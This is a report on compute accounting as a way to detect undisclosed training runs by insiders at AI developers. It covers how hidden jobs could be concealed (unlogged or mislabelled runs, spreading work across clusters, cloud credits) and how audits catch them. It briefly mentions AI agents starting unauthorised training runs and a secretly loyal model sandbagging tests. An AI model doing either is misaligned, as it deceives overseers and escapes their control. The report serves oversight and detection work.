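# Compute accounting to detect undisclosed internal workloads at AI developers

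## What compute accounting is and what it is meant to find

Compute accounting is a way of checking what an AI developer does with its chips. Whoever does the accounting works out how much computing the developer's hardware could have done over some period, adds up the jobs on record, and examines the difference. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so a large training run that nobody declared should turn up as capacity that nobody can explain. ("Compute", in this field, means the computing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it.)

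Most people who have worked on compute accounting meant it for regulators or treaty inspectors. A newer idea is to use it inside a company to find out whether an executive, an employee or an AI agent is using the developer's chips for something that colleagues and the board don't know about. A November 2026 proposal, verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), would have developers regularly publish how they use their compute and have an auditor check the figures.

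### How a developer uses its chips

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day, do most of their AI work on accelerators. These are chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that perform many simple calculations at once. A computer that holds several accelerators is called a node, and a group of nodes connected by a fast network is called a cluster. Any program that runs on this hardware is called a workload, or job.

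The jobs differ a great deal in size and purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, lists seven uses of compute at a frontier company. In pre-training, a model learns from a large body of data; mid-training and post-training then refine it. Evaluation tests the result, and experimentation covers the many smaller jobs researchers run to try out designs and data. The other two uses are forms of inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs. External deployment is inference for customers, while internal inference is for the company's own benefit, for instance by coding and research agents, and may use a model that has not been released to the public.

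Staff usually submit a job to a scheduler, a program that queues requests, finds free nodes, starts each job and releases the nodes when it ends. A request usually includes a user or team name, a number of chips and a project label, so the scheduler's history is the natural place to start tracing chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use, or available, for one hour). Pre-training is a special case because it takes months of planning and reserved hardware. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, frontier companies probably already track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, and the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories.

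### The basic identity

For any period, the accounts have to satisfy one equation:

capacity = logged jobs + idle time + unexplained remainder

Capacity is the number of chips the developer can use, whether owned or rented, multiplied by the hours in the period. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent from cloud companies, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as two that do not own the vast majority of the chips they use. Idle time covers the hours in which chips were unused or out of order. The remainder is the capacity left after subtracting idle time and disclosed workloads.

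For example, suppose a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalent chips (chips of several types, converted to the number of H100s that could do the same work) and runs them for 90 days, which makes 1.08 billion chip-hours. Its accounts for the period might look like this.

| Example developer, 90 days (illustrative) | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,080 million | 100% |
| Logged jobs | 940 million | 87.0% |
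| Idle time, estimated | 110 million | 10.2% |
| Unexplained remainder | 30 million | 2.8% |

Even a gap of 2.8% is equivalent to about 13,900 chips running continuously for the 90 days. That is enough for a large-scale use of compute, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes as what thousands of high-end chips could do over several months.

The equation always balances because the remainder is defined as whatever the other terms don't cover, so any error in those terms also changes the remainder. If the estimate of idle time in the example is off by a fifth in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere from 8 million to 52 million chip-hours, and the accountant can't tell whether it comes from a secret project or from many broken network switches.

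Compute accounting is attractive because it can rule out a large secret job without anyone knowing what that job would look like. If known and verified uses take up nearly all of the capacity, there is no room left for a large unknown one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as summing the declared and verified use, comparing it with total potential use, and showing that too little is left over for a violation.

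### Unlogged jobs and mislabelled jobs

Someone can hide a job from such accounts by keeping it out of the log or by logging it and lying about its purpose. To keep it out of the log, a person with administrator rights might start a program directly on some nodes, bypassing the scheduler, or delete the job's entry afterwards.

An unlogged job enlarges the remainder as long as the culprit cannot alter the auditor's figures for capacity and idle time. A culprit who can also mark the stolen nodes as idle or under repair can remove that increase. Auditors can therefore check for unlogged jobs with a second, independent source on how many chips exist and whether they were busy, such as electrical measurements, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used to detect undeclared training.

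A mislabelled job leaves no gap in the accounts. If the 30 million chip-hours in the example went into a secret model but were logged as "post-training experiments", logged jobs would rise to 970 million and the remainder would fall to zero, so the accounts would look better than before. To catch this, someone would have to check who approved the job, what code it ran and what model it produced.

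*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between measuring a workload's size and identifying its class, such as training or inference. A cloud provider can often infer the class without reading any code, because frontier training has a recognisable pattern. It keeps tens of thousands of accelerators at fairly constant utilisation (the share of peak speed a job achieves), with regular traffic between nodes and little communication with the internet. The paper cites classifiers that distinguished ten AI model architectures with 95% accuracy, but cautions that real data centres are messier than the test data and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. Such classifiers may tell training from inference, but they would not detect an insider's secret training run labelled as an approved one, because its pattern would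 match the label.

An operator can also label a job correctly but misstate its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this can happen innocently. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares at 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) may actually have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. The illustrative developer's H100s each peak at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, the declared run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, while the actual run uses 10.4 million. An auditor who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the extra 3.5 million chip-hours went to repeated calculations or to training another model under cover of the approved one.

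Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on a similar division, with one set of checks on whether declared uses are accurate and another on whether there are undeclared ones. They add that a rational cheat will choose whichever route carries the lowest chance of detection. A company that drives its unexplained remainder down to 1% and never opens a job to see what it was has mostly taught people to fill in the project field. (They also allow for the cheat who declares a forbidden job honestly and hopes that no one notices it lacked approval. Matching logs to approvals deals with that one.)

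### Why look at insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the reason for using such a method to check a company's own leadership. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025, it described such AI as far beyond the systems that then existed. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. With enough AI labour, Davidson and his co-authors argue, a small group or even one person could stage a coup without them.

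Davidson and colleagues connect compute to what they call exclusive access. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many of their own staff, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. As AI takes over AI research, fewer human researchers will need the best models. Senior figures also have a large say in how the company allocates compute, and could direct more of it to their own projects. Extra compute makes even a finished model more capable. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% as it used more computation to answer.

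The same leaders might be able to hide how good their systems are. When the report came out, companies didn't have to disclose publicly what their internally deployed models could do, and they were already using models internally for months before release. OpenAI, for example, had demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and still had not released it. A model with a secret loyalty to one person could even follow an instruction to do badly on tests. Compute is better evidence than test scores in this respect, because scores are easy to lower on purpose, while training or running a large model always occupies chips.

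Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, especially in the military and in AI research. Where full publication would endanger security or trade secrets, they propose sharing the information with several trusted parties: a significant number of the project's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. They want the auditors to have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair.

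They concede "a real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply in part that no leader can abolish government oversight alone, and that ending disclosure would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. They also suggest that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is a guess about character, and the report makes no claim about how common such people are. The point about resistance is stronger for compute accounts, though only for some of them. A chief executive would find it hard to stop a quarterly report that a legislature and an outside auditor expect without anyone noticing, but could quietly switch off an internal dashboard.

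### How the term changed its meaning

The term "compute accounting" predates the concern about undisclosed internal workloads, and its original purpose was more modest. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) wrote that AI developers had no standard way to measure and report the compute behind their results, which made claims hard to compare or verify. They recommended that one or more laboratories estimate the compute for a single project in great detail, and called this a "comprehensive" compute accounting effort. They also suggested that an auditor might uncover unreported activity by noticing that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project. Employees could better hold their organisation to responsible conduct if they knew how it allocated computing power internally. But Brundage and colleagues were unsure whether the measurements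 could be standardised and who should see them, and they judged the method insufficient on its own.

Four years later, Heim and colleagues introduced the term again, to mean a cloud provider estimating how much compute a customer uses on a particular cluster. The provider can do this from billing data, multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or from measurements such as the chips' performance counters, memory traffic and power draw. The purpose was to check compliance with reporting rules like the one in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A customer's total is useful even when the provider doesn't know what the customer ran, because no single job can be larger than the total, and the customer does not have to explain what the rest of the compute was used for.

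Baker and colleagues (2025) use compute accounting to mean verifying both how much compute a party used and that its declared uses account for a high fraction of it. They note the change from the 2024 meaning in a footnote, and Heim and Brundage, who had used the term in the earlier sense, are among the co-authors. The change makes a large practical difference because a job of unknown purpose now counts against the developer, whereas under the 2024 meaning it was simply unknown. Even an honest developer can fall short. If the verifier assumes that jobs run efficiently and the developer's engineers are less skilled than that, the declared work will explain too few chip-hours.

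The older senses of the term are still in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud providers calculate each customer's total FLOP and report it twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the term differently, to mean rules for counting what a model cost to develop, so that companies cannot evade legal thresholds. Baker and colleagues' sense is the relevant one for finding undisclosed workloads.

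### From treaties to insiders

Most of the detailed designs for compute accounting in this sense are for agreements between states or for slowing AI research. Baker and colleagues describe a "Prover", a government or company that must show it is keeping to the rules, and a "Verifier" that does not trust it. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) covers verification between rival states, including for agreements to slow down, and focuses on equipment that inspectors could quickly add to existing data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters, so that inspectors could check it for forbidden new methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing automated AI research through minimum compute allocations, which the government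 would adjust according to measured AI capabilities.

In all of these, the suspect is the company or the whole country. When the suspect is instead one person or a few people inside the company, the company may be the victim, and some of the hardest problems in the treaty designs become easier. Baker and colleagues propose elaborate measures to let a verifier test models and code without being able to steal them, but a company can give its own auditors permission to look. Finance staff know what the company paid for, data-centre staff know which machines were running, and both have reason to help. An ordinary employee also lacks the means to build a secret data centre, which is a central fear in arms control.

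In other ways, an internal audit is harder than a treaty inspection. Treaty inspectors would bring their own instruments, or at least insist on vetting them, whereas an internal auditor starts from logs on systems that the suspect may administer and approvals that the suspect may have signed. This is manageable with a rogue engineer, since someone more senior can order an inquiry, but if the suspect is the chief executive, management approval proves very little and the people who would normally receive the audit may report to the suspect. The insider could also be an AI agent. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect internal AI agents egregiously misusing compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

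Witnesses are a less reliable safeguard than they seem. Much of what Baker and colleagues consider ready to use now relies on whistleblowers and staff interviews, but they say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to leave fewer people who know what a project is doing, perhaps only a handful of senior leaders.

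Compute accounting can also miss small workloads. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for months, and they warn that smaller deployments could fall within the error margins of physical sensors. They also doubt that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. That gap may be acceptable for a treaty, but an insider who already has a finished model and wants only its advice might need 1,000 chips. At the illustrative developer, this is 0.2% of capacity over the 90 days, a tenth of the error in the estimate of idle time.

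## Choosing the size of hidden job that must be found

An insider who took 1,000 of the illustrative developer's 500,000 chips would probably go unnoticed, but one who took 100,000 would not. Whoever designs the accounts has to set, in writing and in advance, the smallest diversion between those two sizes that must be detected. A usable target includes a size, a deadline and a probability of detection. For example, the developer might commit to a 95% chance of detecting any undeclared training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its start.

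The developer must know its capacity and idle time precisely enough to detect a job of the chosen size, and it must reconcile its accounts often enough to meet the deadline. The probability of detection stays below 100% because measurement error might always conceal a job. Baker and colleagues use only a rough size. If it means 3,000 chips for three months, it comes to 6.5 million chip-hours.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

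Researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP, while the accounts are in chip-hours. The conversion is:

chip-hours = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) multiply the result of the same formula by a rental price to estimate what training runs cost.

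An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours. This is 6.5% of the illustrative developer's 1.08 billion chip-hours, or 32,500 chips working for the whole 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 0.065% of the chip-hours, or 325 chips over the same period.

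These figures depend heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume a lower range of 5–20% (1–10% in their appendix) for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 281 million chip-hours, a quarter of the illustrative developer's capacity.

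An inefficient secret job is therefore easier to find, and a cautious auditor should set the target using the highest utilisation that a skilled culprit could reach. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would also make the job harder to find, because it would need fewer chip-hours. Denain and Wu put peak 8-bit performance at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would then need only 46 million chip-hours.

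### How large frontier runs and fleets are

Developers mostly keep the size of their training runs secret. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The estimates for many models are little better than guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds unsurprising given the longer trend.

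Anthropic has since given outsiders a reason to lower their guesses. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training. According to a reply there, the Mythos and Fable models could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

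backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. It also matters for a company watching its own staff. An accounting system built to find runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss a secret equivalent of most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Developers' fleets (all the chips they can use) have grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

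OpenAI had an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over 90 days would have occupied 32% of the 2023 fleet and 8.4% of the 2024 fleet, but only 1.9% of the 2025 fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that imply roughly another fourfold increase for OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents and reduce the run's share to about 0.5%. The November entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI.

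The illustrative developer, with 500,000 chips, would have been a little smaller than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. It is still a reasonable model of a smaller frontier company, but the same hidden job would take up a much smaller share of a market leader's capacity. Such comparisons can be inexact because Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), whereas the conversion above uses the 16-bit peak. The two measures agree only for chips with the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed as the H100.

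Better algorithms shrink the hidden job's share of capacity further, because a culprit needs fewer FLOP each year to reach a given level of capability. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in capability to algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A loss curve alone can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs, but an accounting target has to allow for both. Suppose the illustrative developer's fleet grew fourfold each year while algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability. After two years, a secret model that once took 6.5% of capacity would take 0.1%.

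### A new model, further training or a small adjustment

The largest hidden job an insider is likely to attempt is training a new frontier model from scratch. This would cost less than the developer spent to reach the same point. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. They observe that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the cost. An insider with access to the code and experimental results is better placed than any competitor, so the target should be a job the size of the final run alone.

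An insider could also train an existing model further. This used to need very little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models then made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training, and allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training alone, with o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all built on the same base model, GPT-4o.

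Someone who copied such a base model could therefore gain a great deal without repeating its pre-training. But reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, which gives the accountant one advantage. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would take 28 million chip-hours, four times as many as the same amount of pre-training at 40%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) focuses on pre-training but acknowledges that later agreements may have to focus on post-training or inference. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) identifies a similar gap in limits on AI development based on pre-training loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning. For the same reason, a compute target should cover every kind of training.

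Small adjustments to a model take far less compute than any of this. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Suppose an insider tries to give a model a secret loyalty by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, and the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The job takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 84 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so an eight-chip server could finish it overnight. A loyalty that survives safety testing may well need more compute, but even a thousand times as much would be less than 0.01% of the illustrative developer's capacity. The insider could also slip the data into an approved training run and use almost no extra compute.

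| Hidden job at the example developer (illustrative) | FLOP | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Share of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40% | 351 million | 33% |
| New model | 10²⁶ | 40% | 70 million | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | 10²⁵ | 10% | 28 million | 2.6% |
| New model, smaller | 10²⁵ | 40% | 7 million | 0.65% |
| Modest further training | 10²⁴ | 40% | 0.7 million | 0.065% |
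| Fine-tuning for a secret loyalty | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 40% | 84 | 0.000008% |

No realistic improvement in record-keeping would bring the last of these within reach. A developer worried about secret loyalties has to control who can change its models' weights and training data. Small specialised models with dangerous capabilities escape the accounts for the same reason, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list them among the limits of governing AI through compute. (Covert use of a finished model raises separate difficulties, because it involves no training at all.)

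### How long the accounting period should be

A developer that reconciles its compute accounts every 90 days may find a secret training run only after it has finished. At the illustrative developer, someone using 50,000 chips would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 58 days. If the run began on the first day of the quarter, the model would have existed for about a month before reconciliation even started. If the accounts were weekly, the same run would take up 10% of capacity in the first week's accounts.

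Short periods also make a burst of activity stand out, but they contain more noise. Suppose the illustrative developer's estimate of idle time is off by about 2% of capacity each day, in a random direction. These errors partly cancel over time, so the average error is about 0.6% of capacity over 10 days and about 0.2% over 90 days.

Suppose a hidden run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is completed in 10 days, it needs 29,000 chips and takes 5.9% of capacity over that period, nine times the typical error in a 10-day account. In a 90-day account, the same run takes 0.65% of capacity, about three times the typical error. If the run is instead spread over the full 90 days, it needs 3,250 chips. Every 10-day account then shows 0.65%, which looks like noise, and only the 90-day account reveals the run.

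Averaging helps only with errors that vary from day to day. If the method for estimating idle time is always wrong by 1% in the same direction, averaging over a longer period leaves the error at 1%, which hides the slow run.

The accountants can total the same logs over several periods at once: weekly to catch bursts, quarterly to catch slower jobs, and a running total for the year to catch small amounts taken over a long time. The weekly windows should overlap, because a burst that straddled two separate weeks would be split between their totals. Someone who took 0.5% of the illustrative developer's capacity every quarter would have about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year.

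The longer a training run lasts, the more outdated its chips and algorithms become. Epoch AI uses trends in both to estimate the longest training run that makes sense. However, its estimate applies to developers who compete with one another, and an insider who wants a private model may be willing to wait longer.

### Reasonable targets for accounting alone

For the illustrative developer, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable detection target. If the estimate of idle time could be off by 20%, the error over 90 days is 22 million chip-hours, and the run uses three times that. Detecting it within two or three weeks is realistic if it uses tens of thousands of chips at once. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses only a third as many chip-hours as the error, so accounting would detect it reliably only if it ran as a short burst or if the developer could estimate idle time to within about 2%. A run of 10²⁴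 FLOP is too small for accounting to detect.

The largest companies cannot promise to find jobs this small from company-wide totals. At a company with 7 million H100-equivalents, a 10²⁶ FLOP run is about as hard to detect as a 10²⁵ FLOP run at the illustrative developer, and even a run the size of Grok 4's would use only 2.3% of 90 days' capacity. It makes more sense for these companies to set the target as a share of capacity, perhaps 3% to 5% with present errors, and convert it to FLOP each year. If that amount is larger than the runs that produce their own best models, the accounts are too coarse to detect a hidden run that produces a comparable model.

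The remedy is to keep separate accounts for each cluster. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.5% of a 50,000-chip cluster's capacity over 90 days. A run ten times larger takes the same share of the illustrative developer's whole fleet. Anyone hiding a job would then have to spread it thinly over many clusters, which makes training slower and harder to manage.

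## Counting every chip the developer can use, including at cloud partners

Separate accounts for each cluster are useful only if the list of clusters is complete. Suppose the illustrative developer rents 20,000 chips that its accountants don't know about. The accounts still balance, because the chips' hours are missing from capacity and their jobs are missing from the logs. Over 90 days, those chips could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to verify both how much compute a company has and how the company allocates it.

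Missing chips the developer has is much more dangerous than counting chips it doesn't have. An overcount increases the unexplained remainder, which leads someone to investigate, but work done on missed chips doesn't show up in the remainder at all.

### How many suppliers one developer can have

Anthropic's list would include many suppliers. It gets compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an account of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the prospectus, also lists a five-year equipment lease from Broadcom, up to $86 billion of contracts with the newer cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and more than $20 billion for AMD chips. In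 August, Anthropic also signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a newly launched cloud company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*).

These suppliers provide at least four families of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to chips across providers. That software would be a convenient place to collect job records, but it can't show chips that aren't connected to it.

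SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and it also owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic. To find xAI's capacity, an accountant would have to subtract the chips SpaceX rents out from all the chips it owns. From 2027, either side can end the Anthropic deals on 90 days' notice. If either did, a very large block of chips would move from Anthropic's total to xAI's, and an auditor who saw only one company's books could not be sure that anyone was still counting them.

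Comparing the developer's accounts with the cloud provider's helps a great deal. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 without naming the provider, while SpaceX reported $5.028 billion of revenue from a customer it didn't name. Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If the two figures describe the same deal, they are a good example of what an auditor wants, which is separate accounts from two companies that show almost the same amount.

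### Working through the records

Purchase records are the obvious place to start, but they cover very few of the chips some developers use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). When a developer buys chips, its finance staff keep records of orders and payments, and its data-centre staff sign for deliveries. A senior insider could have an order booked under a misleading heading but could not change the seller's copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. The small number of makers also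 helps a company's auditor, who can ask each seller for the serial numbers of the chips it shipped.

Data-centre inventories list the machines at each site, usually with their location and condition. The staff who maintain these lists can also edit them, so they are weak evidence against anyone with administrator rights. A physical count is a way to check them. For treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. An internal auditor can check a sample instead. Picking entries from the list and finding the machines will catch missing chips, but to catch unlisted ones the auditor must also pick machines in the data centre and look for them on the list.

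A lease leaves records with at least two parties, because the owner needs to collect rent and eventually recover its chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute. An executive might be able to hide such a lease from colleagues but could not alter the partner's copy. Finding every partner may be harder. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that exists to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and had to piece together that company's debts from four other companies' filings. It found another deal, with the cloud company CoreWeave and reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Public filings can therefore help check the developer's list of leases, but they are too incomplete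 to replace it.

The capacity a cloud provider delivers, as recorded in its invoices, can differ widely from what its contracts promise. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing.

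Spending is also a poor measure of capacity. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute came in a quarter when Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion, and Anthropic said this short-term compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts. A dollar bought fewer chip-hours from one supplier than from another, so the auditor needs invoices that list chip types and hours.

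Credits can make even a real invoice misleading. A provider may grant a customer free or prepaid usage, and a team that spends those credits can run a large job while the amount due stays at zero. Accountants who estimate usage from payments will miss that job. The provider still meters it, and the customer's staff can't change the meter, so the auditor should ask for all metered usage, including any covered by credits.

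Records are weakest for subsidiaries, joint ventures and contractors. A contractor may generate training data on chips it rents in its own name. The cloud provider then invoices the contractor, and the developer gets a bill for "data services". The insider who chose the contractor may have some influence over how it words that bill. The developer can require contractors to report their chip-hours for each project and let an auditor see the supporting cloud invoices, but it has to put this in the contract before the work starts.

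### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that providers help oversee AI developers by securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the rules. Heim and his co-authors examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collected much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance.

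| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between nodes | Yes | By changing how the job runs, probably making it slower |
| Node | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | By changing how the job runs, probably making it slower |
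| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing data are the most valuable records for counting chips because they come from the cloud provider, not the developer's executives, and the provider has a strong reason to include every hour it can charge for. However, no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so an auditor has to ask what each line on the bill means. For example, a customer may be billed for hours when it had the chips but wasn't using them.

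Confidentiality limits what providers can confirm for the last row of the table. They generally look at customers' code and data only with permission, when they must to keep a cluster working properly, or when the law compels them. A provider can therefore confirm that 30,000 chips were busy for two months, and perhaps that they were training a model, but not whether it was the model the board had approved. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that customers might one day prove particular facts about a job, such as which dataset it used, through secure areas built into the chips that keep everything else private. When the paper came out in 2024, nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

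Confidentiality also applies to the developer's own records, so a provider will normally want the developer's permission before sharing them with the auditor. The person who gives that permission could be the suspect. The board can deal with this in advance by instructing every provider to send usage statements directly to the auditor, and to tell the board if anyone tries to withdraw the instruction. The statements should cover every account connected with the company, since an insider could open one that the finance department doesn't know about.

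Developers have their own reasons to limit what providers record. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, might learn about its business and compute needs and use that information against it. It expects Anthropic Direct, which reduces its dependence on those suppliers, to make up a growing share of its compute. A fixed-rent lease of dedicated chips would still show how many chips Anthropic had, but the bill would no longer show when it used them.

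### When the provider is not independent

Google and SpaceX each have a business that rents out chips and another that develops AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that such a company shouldn't escape oversight by calling its usage "internal provisions" or by declining to identify itself as a customer. This would close a legal loophole, but the records still wouldn't be independent, because the same chief executive is in charge of both the people using the chips and the people recording who uses them.

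In that case the auditor has to get records from companies that the chief executive doesn't run. Google is both the cloud provider and the developer, but Broadcom supplies the TPUs that the two companies developed together, so it should know how many it has delivered. SpaceX buys from Nvidia, whose sales records could establish the size of SpaceX's fleet, and Anthropic's invoices could confirm how much of that fleet SpaceX had rented out. These records would expose a block of chips missing from the inventory, but they would do little to show who used the remaining chips, because no outside company bills for that use.

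Most providers are separate companies with some ties to the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. A provider with that much at stake might be reluctant to embarrass an important customer, but falsifying an invoice would be much riskier for it than keeping quiet. To hide 20,000 chips, it would have to leave the income from them out of its accounts or attribute it to somebody else, and its auditors might notice. The risk of concealment seems greater with a small provider that depends on one customer for most of its income.

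### Capacity that comes and goes

A fleet changes during the accounting period, so the accountant should add up chip-hours day by day. The table shows one way the illustrative developer could reach its total of 1.08 billion chip-hours.

| Example developer, 90 days (illustrative) | H100-equivalents | Time available | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
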